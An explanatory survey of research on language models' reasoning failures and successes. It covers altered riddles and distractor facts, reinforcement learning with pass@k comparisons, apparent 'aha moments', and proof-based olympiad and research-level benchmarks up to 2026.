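Adding an irrelevant fact to a problem doesn't change the correct method, but the solver has to recognise that the fact is irrelevant. In one of Mirzadeh and colleagues' questions, the task is to find how many kiwis Oliver has after he picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since the small kiwis still count. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted five and answered 185.

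The last column of the table shows how common such mistakes were. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points and o1-preview's by about 15. These drops are too large to be due to chance on tests of this size. The researchers then added eight solved versions of the same question to the prompt, without the irrelevant fact. These examples showed the right calculation, but several models still did no better. Some of the weaker models improved a lot.

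These questions have the same problem as many trick questions. School exercises rarely include a fact for no reason, so pupils learn to use every number. In another question, Liam buys school supplies for $291 at current prices, and the task is to work out what he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. This is clearly wrong, since the task is to find the price now, but the odd phrasing makes the mistake more likely.

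A question about bread is less clear. The task is to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them. The official answer ignores the donation, but a careful reader might think the "if" was meant to change the calculation. Ambiguity of this kind can explain some of the drop, but not the errors on the kiwi problem, since small kiwis clearly still count.

### A condition that rules out the usual method

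The Monty Hall problem with transparent doors belongs to the hardest group of altered problems, in which the familiar method gives a wrong answer, so knowing the original can make a model do worse.

In *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures*, Boye and Moëll (2025) added a fourth square to the top row of a tic-tac-toe board and asked for either a winning strategy for the first player or an explanation of why the game is a draw. Ordinary tic-tac-toe is a draw if both players play well, but on this board the first player can force a win. Suppose she starts on the third square of the top row and her opponent takes the second. She then takes the centre, which threatens a diagonal, so her opponent must block at the bottom left. Now she takes the bottom right corner, threatening both the other diagonal and the third column, and her opponent can block only one of them.

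Four of the eight models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, treated it as obvious that the game is a draw. Boye and Moëll suspect that the many texts about ordinary tic-tac-toe influenced the models. The question leaves little room for another reading, but it is only one question, and each model answered it once.

For *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles by hand, changing conditions or numbers so that the original answer was no longer correct. The models were nearly perfect on the classic versions, but on the variants o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Many wrong answers repeated the stock solution or gave reasons that no longer applied. Two other 2025 benchmarks also change conditions, MATH-Perturb in competition problems and RoR-Bench in simpler ones.

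All of these results come from models that now have successors. The best evidence on 2026 models comes from *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), which removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is simply the next day.

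The researchers gave each of nine models every riddle and its altered version ten times. They asked for one definite answer and a one-sentence explanation, and no model used extended reasoning. They also tested 100 people, who each answered three genuine and three altered riddles on paper. The last column of the table comes from a separate test, in which the models saw the first 40% of a riddle and had to continue it word for word.

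| | Genuine riddles solved | Altered riddles solved | Genuine riddles recalled almost verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, while people did better. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick. Newer or larger models did not always do better. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, solved far more altered riddles than Claude Opus 4.6.

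A question that became popular in early 2026 produces a similar failure without altering a known riddle. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces it to a post on the social network Mastodon. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there, but all four chatbots the poster asked recommended walking. The familiar pattern is the everyday advice to walk short distances, and the question never states the condition that overrides it.

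In *The Model Says Walk* (2026), six of seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the question, and the seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six. The experiment then varied the distance and measured how strongly each model leaned towards walking. Trips to a coffee shop, where distance is a sensible guide, served as a comparison. Every model leaned further towards driving as the distance grew, just as it did for the coffee shop, although a model that understood the purpose of the trip would prefer driving at any distance. The need to bring the car shifted preferences towards driving by a roughly constant amount, which in six models was too small to outweigh the short distance.

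The same was true of GPT-OSS-120B, although it gave the right answer because the push was strong enough in its case. A correct answer to the car-wash question is therefore weak evidence that a model understands why the car must come along. As late as July 2026, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reported answers from Gemini and DeepSeek that recommended walking. DeepSeek's answer even included a remark that the question was trickier than it sounds.

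### How common a problem and its answer are

R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues offered a general explanation for such failures in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). Because models learn by predicting text, the researchers expected a model's accuracy to depend on how common the task is in that text and how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text, even when frequency is logically irrelevant to the task. For example, people online often hide spoilers by shifting every letter 13 places along the alphabet, but hardly anyone shifts letters by 12. A short program decodes both equally well, but a language model should do better with 13.

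For altered riddles, the account predicts that the better a model knows a riddle, the more often it should solve the genuine version and the less often the altered one. Fascendini and colleagues found both effects using their recall test. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving the genuine version were 43% higher and its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower. This is a correlation, but a general lack of ability would not produce opposite effects on the two versions.

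Frequency can't be the whole explanation, however. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the same share of riddles almost verbatim, but Claude solved 35% of the altered versions and Gemini solved 86%. Knowing the original makes a model more likely to give the stock answer, and the strength of this effect evidently varies between models. The experiment doesn't show why Gemini 3.1 Pro did better.

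The question about Alice's brother fits this account less well. Its answer is M + 1, the same as for the question about the number of girls, so the frequency of the answer can't explain why models failed on only one of them. Perhaps counting girls is the more common task in training text. To explain the effect of the numbers, one would also have to assume that families with four sisters and one brother are much rarer in text than families with one sister and four brothers. Nobody has measured either frequency. Without an independent measure of frequency, such as the recall test, the account can explain almost any result after the fact.

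One defence of the models also relies on frequency: if nearly every text that looks like a riddle contains a trick, it is sensible to look for one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that this only redescribes the failure, because the model still hasn't checked whether the question needs a trick. The defence does explain why the errors are predictable, but looking for a trick by default serves people badly when their problem differs from the usual one. The riddle of the cowboy who leaves on Monday shows how little checking would be needed.

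### People, ambiguous questions and longer reasoning

People fall for altered questions too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, although the ark was Noah's. The comparison in *The Riddle Riddle* may make people look better than they are, because its participants solved only half of the genuine riddles and the researchers excluded the few answers from people who already knew the riddle. A fair comparison would test people who know the original answers by heart, as the models often do. The study therefore does not show that people resist a memorised answer better than models. This limitation does not affect the finding that the models were wrong about half the time on easy questions.

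Some of the altered riddles are also open to dispute. One asks when Christmas ends, and the answer key accepts only 25 December, although in some traditions the season lasts into January. Asking "How is that possible?" about something ordinary also suggests a catch. The researchers partly allowed for this by accepting other answers that made sense. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the human participants scored above 80% with the same answer key, so faulty questions can't account for most of Claude Opus 4.6's errors.

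The objection is stronger against *PHANTOM RECALL*. In one of its classic puzzles, a dog crosses a river without getting its fur wet because the river is frozen. The altered version takes place on a hot, rainy day, and the expected answer is that the dog is bald. This replaces one trick with another, so a model that answers incorrectly may still have noticed the change. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote 43 open-ended variants to narrow the possible answers. For the dog puzzle, they asked whether a frozen river or a bald dog was more likely.

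Longer reasoning helps, because a model that writes out more of its reasoning has more chances to return to the changed condition. On the *PHANTOM RECALL* variants, o3, which reasons at length, solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 missed. Reasoning may not be the only cause, since the two models differ in other ways. The gap was much smaller between Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 87 puzzles, and the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, which solved 72. o3 still failed on 60 of the 149 variants, too many to be explained by a few doubtful questions.

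Nezhurina and colleagues found similarly mixed results. On a harder family puzzle about cousins, o1-preview was almost always right, whatever the numbers, while GPT-4o was right less than 20% of the time. But on a puzzle about two circles of colleagues, o1-preview's success rate ranged from below 60% to above 80% when only one number changed. It is unknown whether longer reasoning would help the 2026 models in *The Riddle Riddle*, because they had to answer immediately and explain their answers in a single sentence.

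Four models recognised that the first player can win the enlarged tic-tac-toe game, and three of them were reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1). All four avoided the familiar answer, but none gave a complete winning strategy. Some of their strategies would have led to a draw or even a loss.

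## Whether training gives models new ideas or more practice with old ones

On altered puzzles, reasoning models avoided the familiar wrong answer more often than older models did. Much of their training rewards correct answers, and researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new methods or only makes it more reliable with the methods it already had. The difference hardly matters on routine problems, but greater reliability does not help on an insight problem if the model has only the wrong methods.

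### How the reward favours familiar methods

A common version of training on checkable answers, called GRPO, compares a group of the model's attempts at the same problem. With a reward of 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for an incorrect one, each attempt gets a score:

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. A correct attempt scores about +1.73 and an incorrect one about −0.58. The procedure makes text with a positive score more probable and text with a negative score less probable.

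If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every score is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from. If a problem needs an idea that occurs in one attempt in 1,000, a group of eight attempts will contain it less than 1% of the time.

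Unusual solutions are at a disadvantage even on problems the model can solve. Suppose 30% of its attempts succeed by a familiar method and 0.1% by an unusual one. Both receive the same reward, so training reinforces 300 examples of the familiar method for every example of the unusual one. As the familiar method becomes more probable, the unusual one may become so rare that it never appears.

Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, started with no knowledge of human play and kept improving through reinforcement learning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, suggest why language models differ. There are vastly more possible texts than possible Go moves, so a language model that started from nothing would almost never find a correct solution. It has to start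 from what it learned by predicting text. Attempts that stray far from that are mostly nonsense and earn no reward, so training tends to keep the model close to what it would have written anyway.

### How training could still produce new solutions

A new solution may consist entirely of familiar steps. If a solution requires ten choices and a model makes each one correctly half the time, it will get all ten right about once in 1,024 attempts. But the same choices may come up in easier problems, where the model succeeds often enough to earn rewards. If practice on those problems raises its accuracy to 90% per choice, it will solve the hard problem about 35% of the time, without having earned a reward on it before. Gangloff would call this recombination, but the model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach.

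A model may also find a solution through long search. If each approach to a problem has a 5% chance of working, and the model can tell when one works, a reasoning trace with room for twenty independent approaches has a 64% chance of success. When the trace succeeds, the reward strengthens everything in it, including general habits such as trying small cases and comparing failed attempts.

Such habits can lead to an idea. Placing 30 dominoes on the cut chessboard always leaves two squares of the same colour. A solver who compares several failed arrangements may notice this and arrive at the colouring argument, which would be new to that solver even though it came from a routine search.

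### Counting successes over many attempts

To find out whether training enlarges the range of problems a model can solve, researchers compare pass@1, the chance that one attempt is correct, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is. They have the model make n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one.

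Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and one is correct. Then pass@1 is 1 − 9/10, or 10%. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 126 of them leave out the correct one, so pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. Over many repetitions of the experiment, this formula gives the right average. Treating 10% as the model's true success rate and calculating 1 − 0.9⁵ gives 41% here, and that method is too low on average.

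A trained model can have a higher pass@1 than the original model but a lower pass@k. For example, a model might solve each of two test problems in 5% of its attempts before training, then solve one in 90% of its attempts and never solve the other after training. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%. The trained model is the better choice for someone who can't tell which of 256 attempts is right, but it has lost the original model's ability to solve the second problem.

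### Base models catch up

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen and Llama models, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, before training on checkable answers (the base models) and after it. They used six mathematics benchmarks and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models were ahead with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and usually overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts.

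The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came early in training, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. But three of the six training algorithms tested raised pass@256 on these problems, by at most 0.6 points. On MATH500, an easier set, all six raised it, by at most 1.2 points. A short period of training therefore seems to leave the range of solvable problems about the same.

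Another comparison used the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Given many attempts, the base model solved 23. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. For two problems, the researchers calculated how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions, and found that these resembled what the base model already tended to write. Two problems are a very small sample, but the finding agrees with the other results.

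Reduced variety explains only part of the loss. Training makes a model's attempts more alike, so Yue and colleagues increased the randomness of a trained model until its output was as varied as the base model's. It then did slightly better at large k but still fell short of the base model. However, a small model can learn to solve more problems by imitating a much stronger one. A small model trained to imitate long traces by DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k.

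### Lucky answers, longer training and outside help

A high pass@k may, however, reflect luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. A base model that writes many different bad solutions may therefore appear able to solve a wide range of problems.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them at least once with correct reasoning. On AIME, they first removed problems that the model could guess, which left 18. The base model solved seven of these in fewer than 5% of attempts, and five had at least one correct solution, with one case unclear. The trained model solved six such problems, four of them with correct reasoning. These numbers are too small to compare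 the models on the hardest problems. Programming tests are better evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck, and base models caught up there too.

Judging whether a solution is correct is also harder than it sounds, as one of the two AIME solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct examples illustrates. In the problem, 195 of 900 residents own a diamond ring, 367 own a set of golf clubs, 562 own a spade and all 900 own a bag of sweets. Of the 900, 437 own exactly two of these things and 234 own exactly three. The task is to find how many own all four.

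The base model finds the right equation, which simplifies to 900 = 2,024 − 905 − 3x, but it writes 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel out, so it still gets the correct answer, 73. This counts as a success if the question is whether the base model knows the method, but its reasoning is faulty. Cai and colleagues note that studies that assess the reasoning as well as the answer have judged the training more favourably.

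Others argue that the training has to be longer. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues concluded that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training could take a model past its base model. But in their experiment, pass@256 was still falling after 450 steps, so extra steps alone don't seem to be enough. Cai and colleagues describe the more successful approach as longer, carefully controlled training.

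The researchers' own method adds a teacher's worked solutions to reinforcement learning. They had each model attempt every training problem up to 256 times to find problems it solved very rarely or never. They then picked ten of each kind, briefly trained the model on the teacher's solutions to them, and continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. They did this three times, so each model saw about 60 worked solutions. Averaged over five models and three benchmarks, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning alone.

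Sixty solutions can't have contained the specific ideas needed to solve hundreds of test problems. They more probably taught general habits, since the researchers had asked the teacher to explore several paths and check its work in each solution. If so, a model can solve more problems with the knowledge it already has by searching better. However, the scores count final answers, so some of the gain may be luck.

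### Harder, combined and unfamiliar problems

Another weakness of comparing base and trained models is that nobody knows exactly which methods the base model picked up from its training text, so it is hard to say whether a solution is new to it. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues gained some control by choosing which methods the model would practise. They wrote 40 problem templates across six areas of mathematics, designed each template around one method, and built three kinds of test from them.

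The exploratory test requires the same method on a harder problem. In training, for instance, the model counts the rectangles whose sides lie on the sides or diagonals of a regular octagon. In the test, it has to do the same for a twelve-sided figure.

The compositional test combines two methods that the model has practised separately, finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial. In the test, the model has to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The polynomials factor as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.

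In the transformative test, the practised method becomes far too slow and the model needs a different one. A training problem asks how many five-letter words one can form from three c's, two a's and two t's. Counting the words for each of the six possible combinations of letters gives 130. The test problem asks for the number of words of length n when there are three different letters and n − 1 copies of each. The number of combinations now grows with n, but of the 3ⁿ words one could write with unlimited copies, only the three that repeat a single letter throughout need more than n − 1 copies, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

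The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 1,000 problems for each test setting. In *OMEGA*, a summary for the research institute Ai2, Dziri (2025) reports average gains on the exploratory test of 38 percentage points on problems of the practised difficulty and 19 on harder ones. On logic-grid puzzles, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the practised difficulty and reached 83% on harder puzzles. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the practised difficulty and 8 on harder problems. The gains eventually disappeared as difficulty increased. On the hardest greatest-common-divisor problems, accuracy stayed at 3%, even when the training included problems only one level easier.

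On the compositional test, practice improved the separate skills but barely improved the ability to combine them. Accuracy at counting regions in rotated polygons, for example, rose from 13% to 69%, while accuracy on combined problems typically rose by less than 6 percentage points. In follow-up experiments with closely related pairs of skills, the gain was 7.5 to 15 points. These results weakly support the idea that models can build new solutions by chaining familiar steps.

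On the transformative test, accuracy stayed low after training and was often zero. It rose by 10 points in one of the seven settings, but Sun and colleagues found from the traces that the model was still using the practised method and had succeeded on variants simple enough for that method to work. In a setting about the rank of matrices, training raised accuracy on familiar problems by 56 points but lowered it on the test problems, from 70% before training to 40% after.

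This is the clearest evidence that training on checkable answers can displace useful alternative methods, but the experiment's design made that outcome likely. Training on a thousand problems that all reward one method teaches a model to use that method. Developers train their models on a far wider mixture of problems, where switching methods often helps. The "new" methods are also new only relative to the training problems. Subtracting the forbidden cases from the total is a textbook technique that a larger model would probably know well. The results therefore apply mainly to a small model after narrow training.

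### Changing approach in the middle of a solution

In some traces, the model seems to have an insight partway through a solution. It writes something like "Wait, let's re-evaluate" and changes its approach. The DeepSeek-R1 paper highlighted one such "aha moment" in one of its models, and many readers took it as a sign that training had taught the model to notice and correct its own mistakes.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested how often these changes occur and whether they help. They trained three small Qwen and Llama models with GRPO and saved copies along the way. The copies then solved mathematics problems from MATH-500, and one of the models also did cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player moves vehicles to free a car. GPT-4o read more than a million traces and marked those in which the model really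 changed its approach. Its judgements agreed well with those of human readers.

Only about 6% of all traces contained a change of approach, and on mathematics these traces were much less accurate than the others.

| MATH-500 | Traces with a change | Accuracy without a change | Accuracy with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
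| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |

Part of the gap arises because models change approach more often on hard problems. When the researchers compared the smallest Qwen model's attempts at the same problem, the gap shrank from about 18 points to about 8. The remaining gap does not show that changing approach does harm, since a model may change because it started badly. Changing approach seems to be a sign of trouble, and it did not become more useful as training went on.

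The researchers also applied a stricter definition of an aha moment. It required that earlier versions of the model had failed on the problem and rarely changed approach, and that attempts in which the model changed approach now did better than average. Fewer than 2% of cases met this definition.

Telling the model to reconsider worked better. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro let the smallest model finish its solution, then told it to reconsider and answer again. On MATH-500, its accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. About 50,600 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong. Chance alone can't explain the gain, because a fresh attempt would have had the same average accuracy as the first. On crossword clues, the gain was less than half a percentage point.

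A model that revises its work without a good way to check it can also abandon a correct solution. Dziri reports that about 38% of DeepSeek-R1's wrong responses on OMEGA had contained the right answer earlier. Longer reasoning traces therefore help with insight problems only if the model can recognise a good idea when it produces one.

These results don't rule out insight in language models. GPT-4o looked for words such as "wait" and for visible changes of plan, so it could not have detected a model that took an original approach from the first line. By current standards, most of the models tested were also small and wrote short traces.

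### Insight, brute force and knowledge in finished solutions

Researchers can also look for insight in how models solve problems that allow both a clever solution and a laborious one. For *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) collected the 250 hardest mathematics puzzles and the 250 hardest logic puzzles from the website Braingle, then removed unclear ones, leaving 242 and 236. They call a solution brute force if it works through possibilities until one fits, and creative if an insight reduces the work.

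One puzzle asks for a six-digit number. According to its longest clue, if you add the six numbers formed by rotating the digits, the first and last digits of the sum match the last two digits of the original number. Each digit appears once in every place across the six rotations, so their sum is 111,111 times the sum of the digits. Another clue states that the sum of the digits equals the number formed by the last two digits. Given that, the longest clue only requires that the last two digits add up to less than ten.

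A person who sees this can discard most candidates at once. OpenAI's o3 missed the shortcut but still got the right answer. It left the long clue until last, then wrote out all six rotations of 416723, added them up to 2,555,553 and confirmed that the digits matched.

o3 solved 79.6% of the mathematics puzzles and 68.4% of the logic puzzles, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 66.8% and 44.6%. All seven models found a sizable share of their solutions without brute force, but they also used it on some puzzles whose published solution did not need it. Stronger models did so less often. A hint reduced brute force, as did a prompt that discouraged guesswork. Models used brute force more often on puzzles whose published solution they could not summarise accurately, which suggests that they used it when they did not understand the idea behind the solution.

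These results call for caution for two reasons. First, the researchers used o3 to grade answers and identify brute-force solutions, including in its own work. They checked its grading on 20 answers per model and found no errors. Second, the puzzles and their solutions had been on a public website, so a "creative" solution may be one the model remembered. Han and colleagues argue that the models' many failures make extensive contamination unlikely, but this doesn't show that the successes were original.

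*Beyond benchmark scores* (Ho, Denain and Glazer, June 2025) reports a similar mixture in an early reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini. Fourteen mathematicians read 29 traces of the model working on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard final-answer problems. OpenAI supplied the traces, 13 of which ended in a correct answer. Newer models have long since surpassed o3-mini.

The readers agreed that o3-mini had extensive knowledge. In about two thirds of the traces, they gave it at least three points out of five for finding relevant theorems, and it often found them even when the problem's author had disguised the required techniques. But about three quarters of the traces contained invented or misremembered details. In a substantial minority of the correct traces, the model skipped part of the intended reasoning, for example by guessing a pattern and using it without proof.

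Many readers of o3-mini's traces considered a lack of creativity its most serious weakness. One wrote that the model had "a small number of its favourite ideas" and made no real progress once it had tried them all. Another compared it to a well-read graduate student who can name many results but can't extend them. The traces don't show whether o3-mini couldn't produce further ideas or hadn't learned to keep searching.

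### Too little insight, or less need for it

This evidence can be interpreted in two ways. One is that language models lack insight, and training makes them faster and more reliable at using a fixed set of methods. The other is that they have read so much and can search for so long that they need insight less often than people do. Both interpretations predict that a model will do well when the necessary idea is in its training data, so success on ordinary competition problems does not help decide between them.

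If models lack insight, more attempts should help only until the model has tried every method it knows, and a hint that supplies the missing idea should turn many failures into successes. If search can take the place of insight, success should keep rising with the number and length of attempts, and rise fastest on problems where the model can easily test an approach, for instance by running a program on small cases. The remaining failures should be on problems where a wrong approach gives no clue to a better one.

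The evidence is mixed. The base model that Yue and colleagues tested solved 10% of competition problems in one attempt and 69% when given 256, so repeated attempts can solve many more problems. The transformative test in OMEGA favours the view that training gives models more practice with old ideas, since training did almost nothing for problems that needed another method. But the test used a small model, and training on a single method is a poor way to teach a model to search for others.

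Hints helped less in the puzzle study than one would expect if missing ideas caused most of the failures. They raised o3's score on the mathematics puzzles from 79.6% to 82.8% and DeepSeek-R1's from 66.8% to 72.4%, each about a sixth of the possible improvement. Perhaps the models usually failed for other reasons, such as misreading the puzzle or making mistakes while solving it. But the hints came from the website or the researchers' annotators, and many may not have revealed the key idea.

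Newer models have settled some open problems, so they can evidently find solutions that nobody had published. This counts against the simplest version of the first reading, in which a model can only reproduce solutions it has seen. It does not show how the models found the new solutions. They may have used systematic search, and if such a search reliably solves a problem, that problem is routine for the model that runs it.

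Researchers could test whether a model lacks insight by giving it more and more attempts at problems with short solutions that depend on an unpublished idea. If its success rate stayed near zero however many attempts it made, but jumped when someone told it the idea, that would be strong evidence that it lacks insight. If the rate rose steadily with more attempts, the main effect of the missing insight would be that the model needed more attempts.

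## What models have proved: olympiads, research questions and open problems

Olympiad problems come close to a test of this kind. Their solutions are short and often depend on an idea that the problem statement doesn't suggest. The organisers keep the problems secret until the day of the contest, so a model released before then can't have seen them. But olympiad problems resemble one another, so a model trained on thousands of past solutions may already have learned the idea from a related problem.

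### The 2025 US olympiad

The USA Mathematical Olympiad sets six proof problems, each worth seven points. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) began testing models on the 2025 problems within hours of their release. They eventually tested eleven reasoning models, each four times per problem. Two graders marked each problem, and all the graders had been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad or had reached the final stage of selection for one.

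Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25%, and an updated DeepSeek-R1 from late May scored highest, at 30%. It is unclear whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was available before the contest. Petrov and colleagues say it was, but *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later report from the same two institutions, reports that the best model available before the contest scored just below 5%.

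The four best models earned most of their points on problems 1 and 4, the easiest. Problem 1 asks for a proof that, for any fixed k and d, every digit of nᵏ in base 2n is greater than d for every large enough odd n. For k = 2, the proof takes one line. Since n² = ((n − 1)/2) × 2n + n, the two digits are (n − 1)/2 and n, and both grow with n. A similar argument works for larger k, where the digit i places to the left of the last one is at least n/2ⁱ, rounded down, because n is odd.

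No model averaged more than 0.3 points on problem 5. The task is to find every k such that, for every n, n + 1 divides the sum of the k-th powers of C(n, 0), C(n, 1), …, C(n, n). When n = 2, the sum is 1 + 2ᵏ + 1, which is a multiple of 3 only if k is even, so no odd k works. Small cases suggest that every even k works (when k = 2 and n = 3, the sum is 1 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 20, a multiple of 4), and the hard part is proving this for all n.

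The graders noted the first error in each failed solution and sorted it into one of four classes:

- A logic error was a fallacy or an unjustified leap.
- An assumption error introduced an unproven or false claim that later steps relied on.
- A creativity error was a fundamentally wrong strategy, chosen because the model had not found the right one.
- An algebra or arithmetic error was a serious miscalculation.

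Logic errors were the most common. For example, o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial. Most of the models calculated well, even without tools.

This count probably understates how often a missing idea was the cause. A model that lacks the key idea can write a plausible but invalid step instead, which the graders would record as a logic error. Petrov and colleagues also noticed that a model often tried the same wrong strategy in every attempt, so more attempts of that kind would have helped very little.

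Other errors seemed to be habits from problems that require only a final answer. Models often checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern held in general, which is a good way to guess an answer but doesn't prove it. On problem 5, QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, then gave only the number 2 as its final answer. The researchers attribute this to training that rewards a model for putting one short result in a box. Gemini 2.5 Pro frequently cited sources that do not exist. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, although in two attempts at problem 2, o3 said it had not.

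### The 2026 paper and official gradings

Petrov and colleagues concluded that language models were "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning". That was a fair description of the models they tested, but it was out of date within a year.

| 2025 paper | Score | 2026 paper | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 30% | GPT-5.5 | 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | GPT-5.4 | 95.2% |
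| o3 | 22% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.4% |
| o4-mini | 19% | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 5% | Kimi K2.6 | 51.2% |
| Claude 3.7 | 4% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% |

The 2026 scores come from MathArena, the testing platform that *Beyond Benchmarks* describes. Language models graded the solutions first, and people then reviewed all of them. Because the contest has only six problems, the scores are much better evidence of the general trend than of how similar models rank. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, a month after the contest, so contamination could have raised that model's score.

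DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, run inside a program that organises its attempts, got 86% of the points on the Putnam competition of December 2025, a contest for undergraduates with twelve proof problems. That would have placed it among the top three human participants. The MathArena team ran models available at the time, so contamination can't explain the result. The team submitted six sets of solutions, and the official jury graded them knowing that they came from language models.

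Developers' announcements need more care, because the developer may choose both the graders and which attempt they see. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both systems solved all but the last of the six problems. The contest's coordinators graded Google's solutions, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's at the company's request.

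The best models have therefore overcome most of the weaknesses that graders saw in early 2025. To score 98% on proof problems, a model must find a workable strategy for practically every problem and include the essential steps. Some of the graders' comments on the 2026 paper were about style. They found GPT-5.4's proofs clear and well structured, but many of GLM 5's long-winded. Qwen3.5-397B still left out important details.

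On longer problems, the main danger seems to be gaps in the proof. *RMA* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes research-level proofs that are convincing line by line but incomplete. The model may leave a key lemma unproved, cite a result that does not support the claim, or state the outcome of a calculation that nobody has run. These gaps are harder to catch than the bad arguments of 2025 because a reader has to notice what is missing.

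Most new olympiad problems may now be routine for these models, so the rise in scores doesn't necessarily reflect more insight. Research questions are a better test because they have less in common with one another.

### Research questions that people have already answered

ArXivMath, one of MathArena's research benchmarks, has 103 questions from papers posted between January and April 2026. A language model turns the main result in a paper's abstract into a question with a definite answer, such as a number or formula. Automatic checks then remove questions that are ambiguous or answered in earlier work, and a person reviews the rest. Without tools, GPT-5.5 answered 74% correctly, GPT-5.4 67% and Claude Opus 4.6 58%.

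These are final-answer problems, so a model can guess a formula from small cases without being able to prove it. A companion benchmark, ArXivLean, requires formal proofs of 41 recent results, and GPT-5.5 proved seven of them (17%). The two scores measure different things, because a model may know how to prove a result and still fail to write the proof in Lean. Some of the ArXivLean proofs may need thousands of lines of code on topics that nobody has formalised before.

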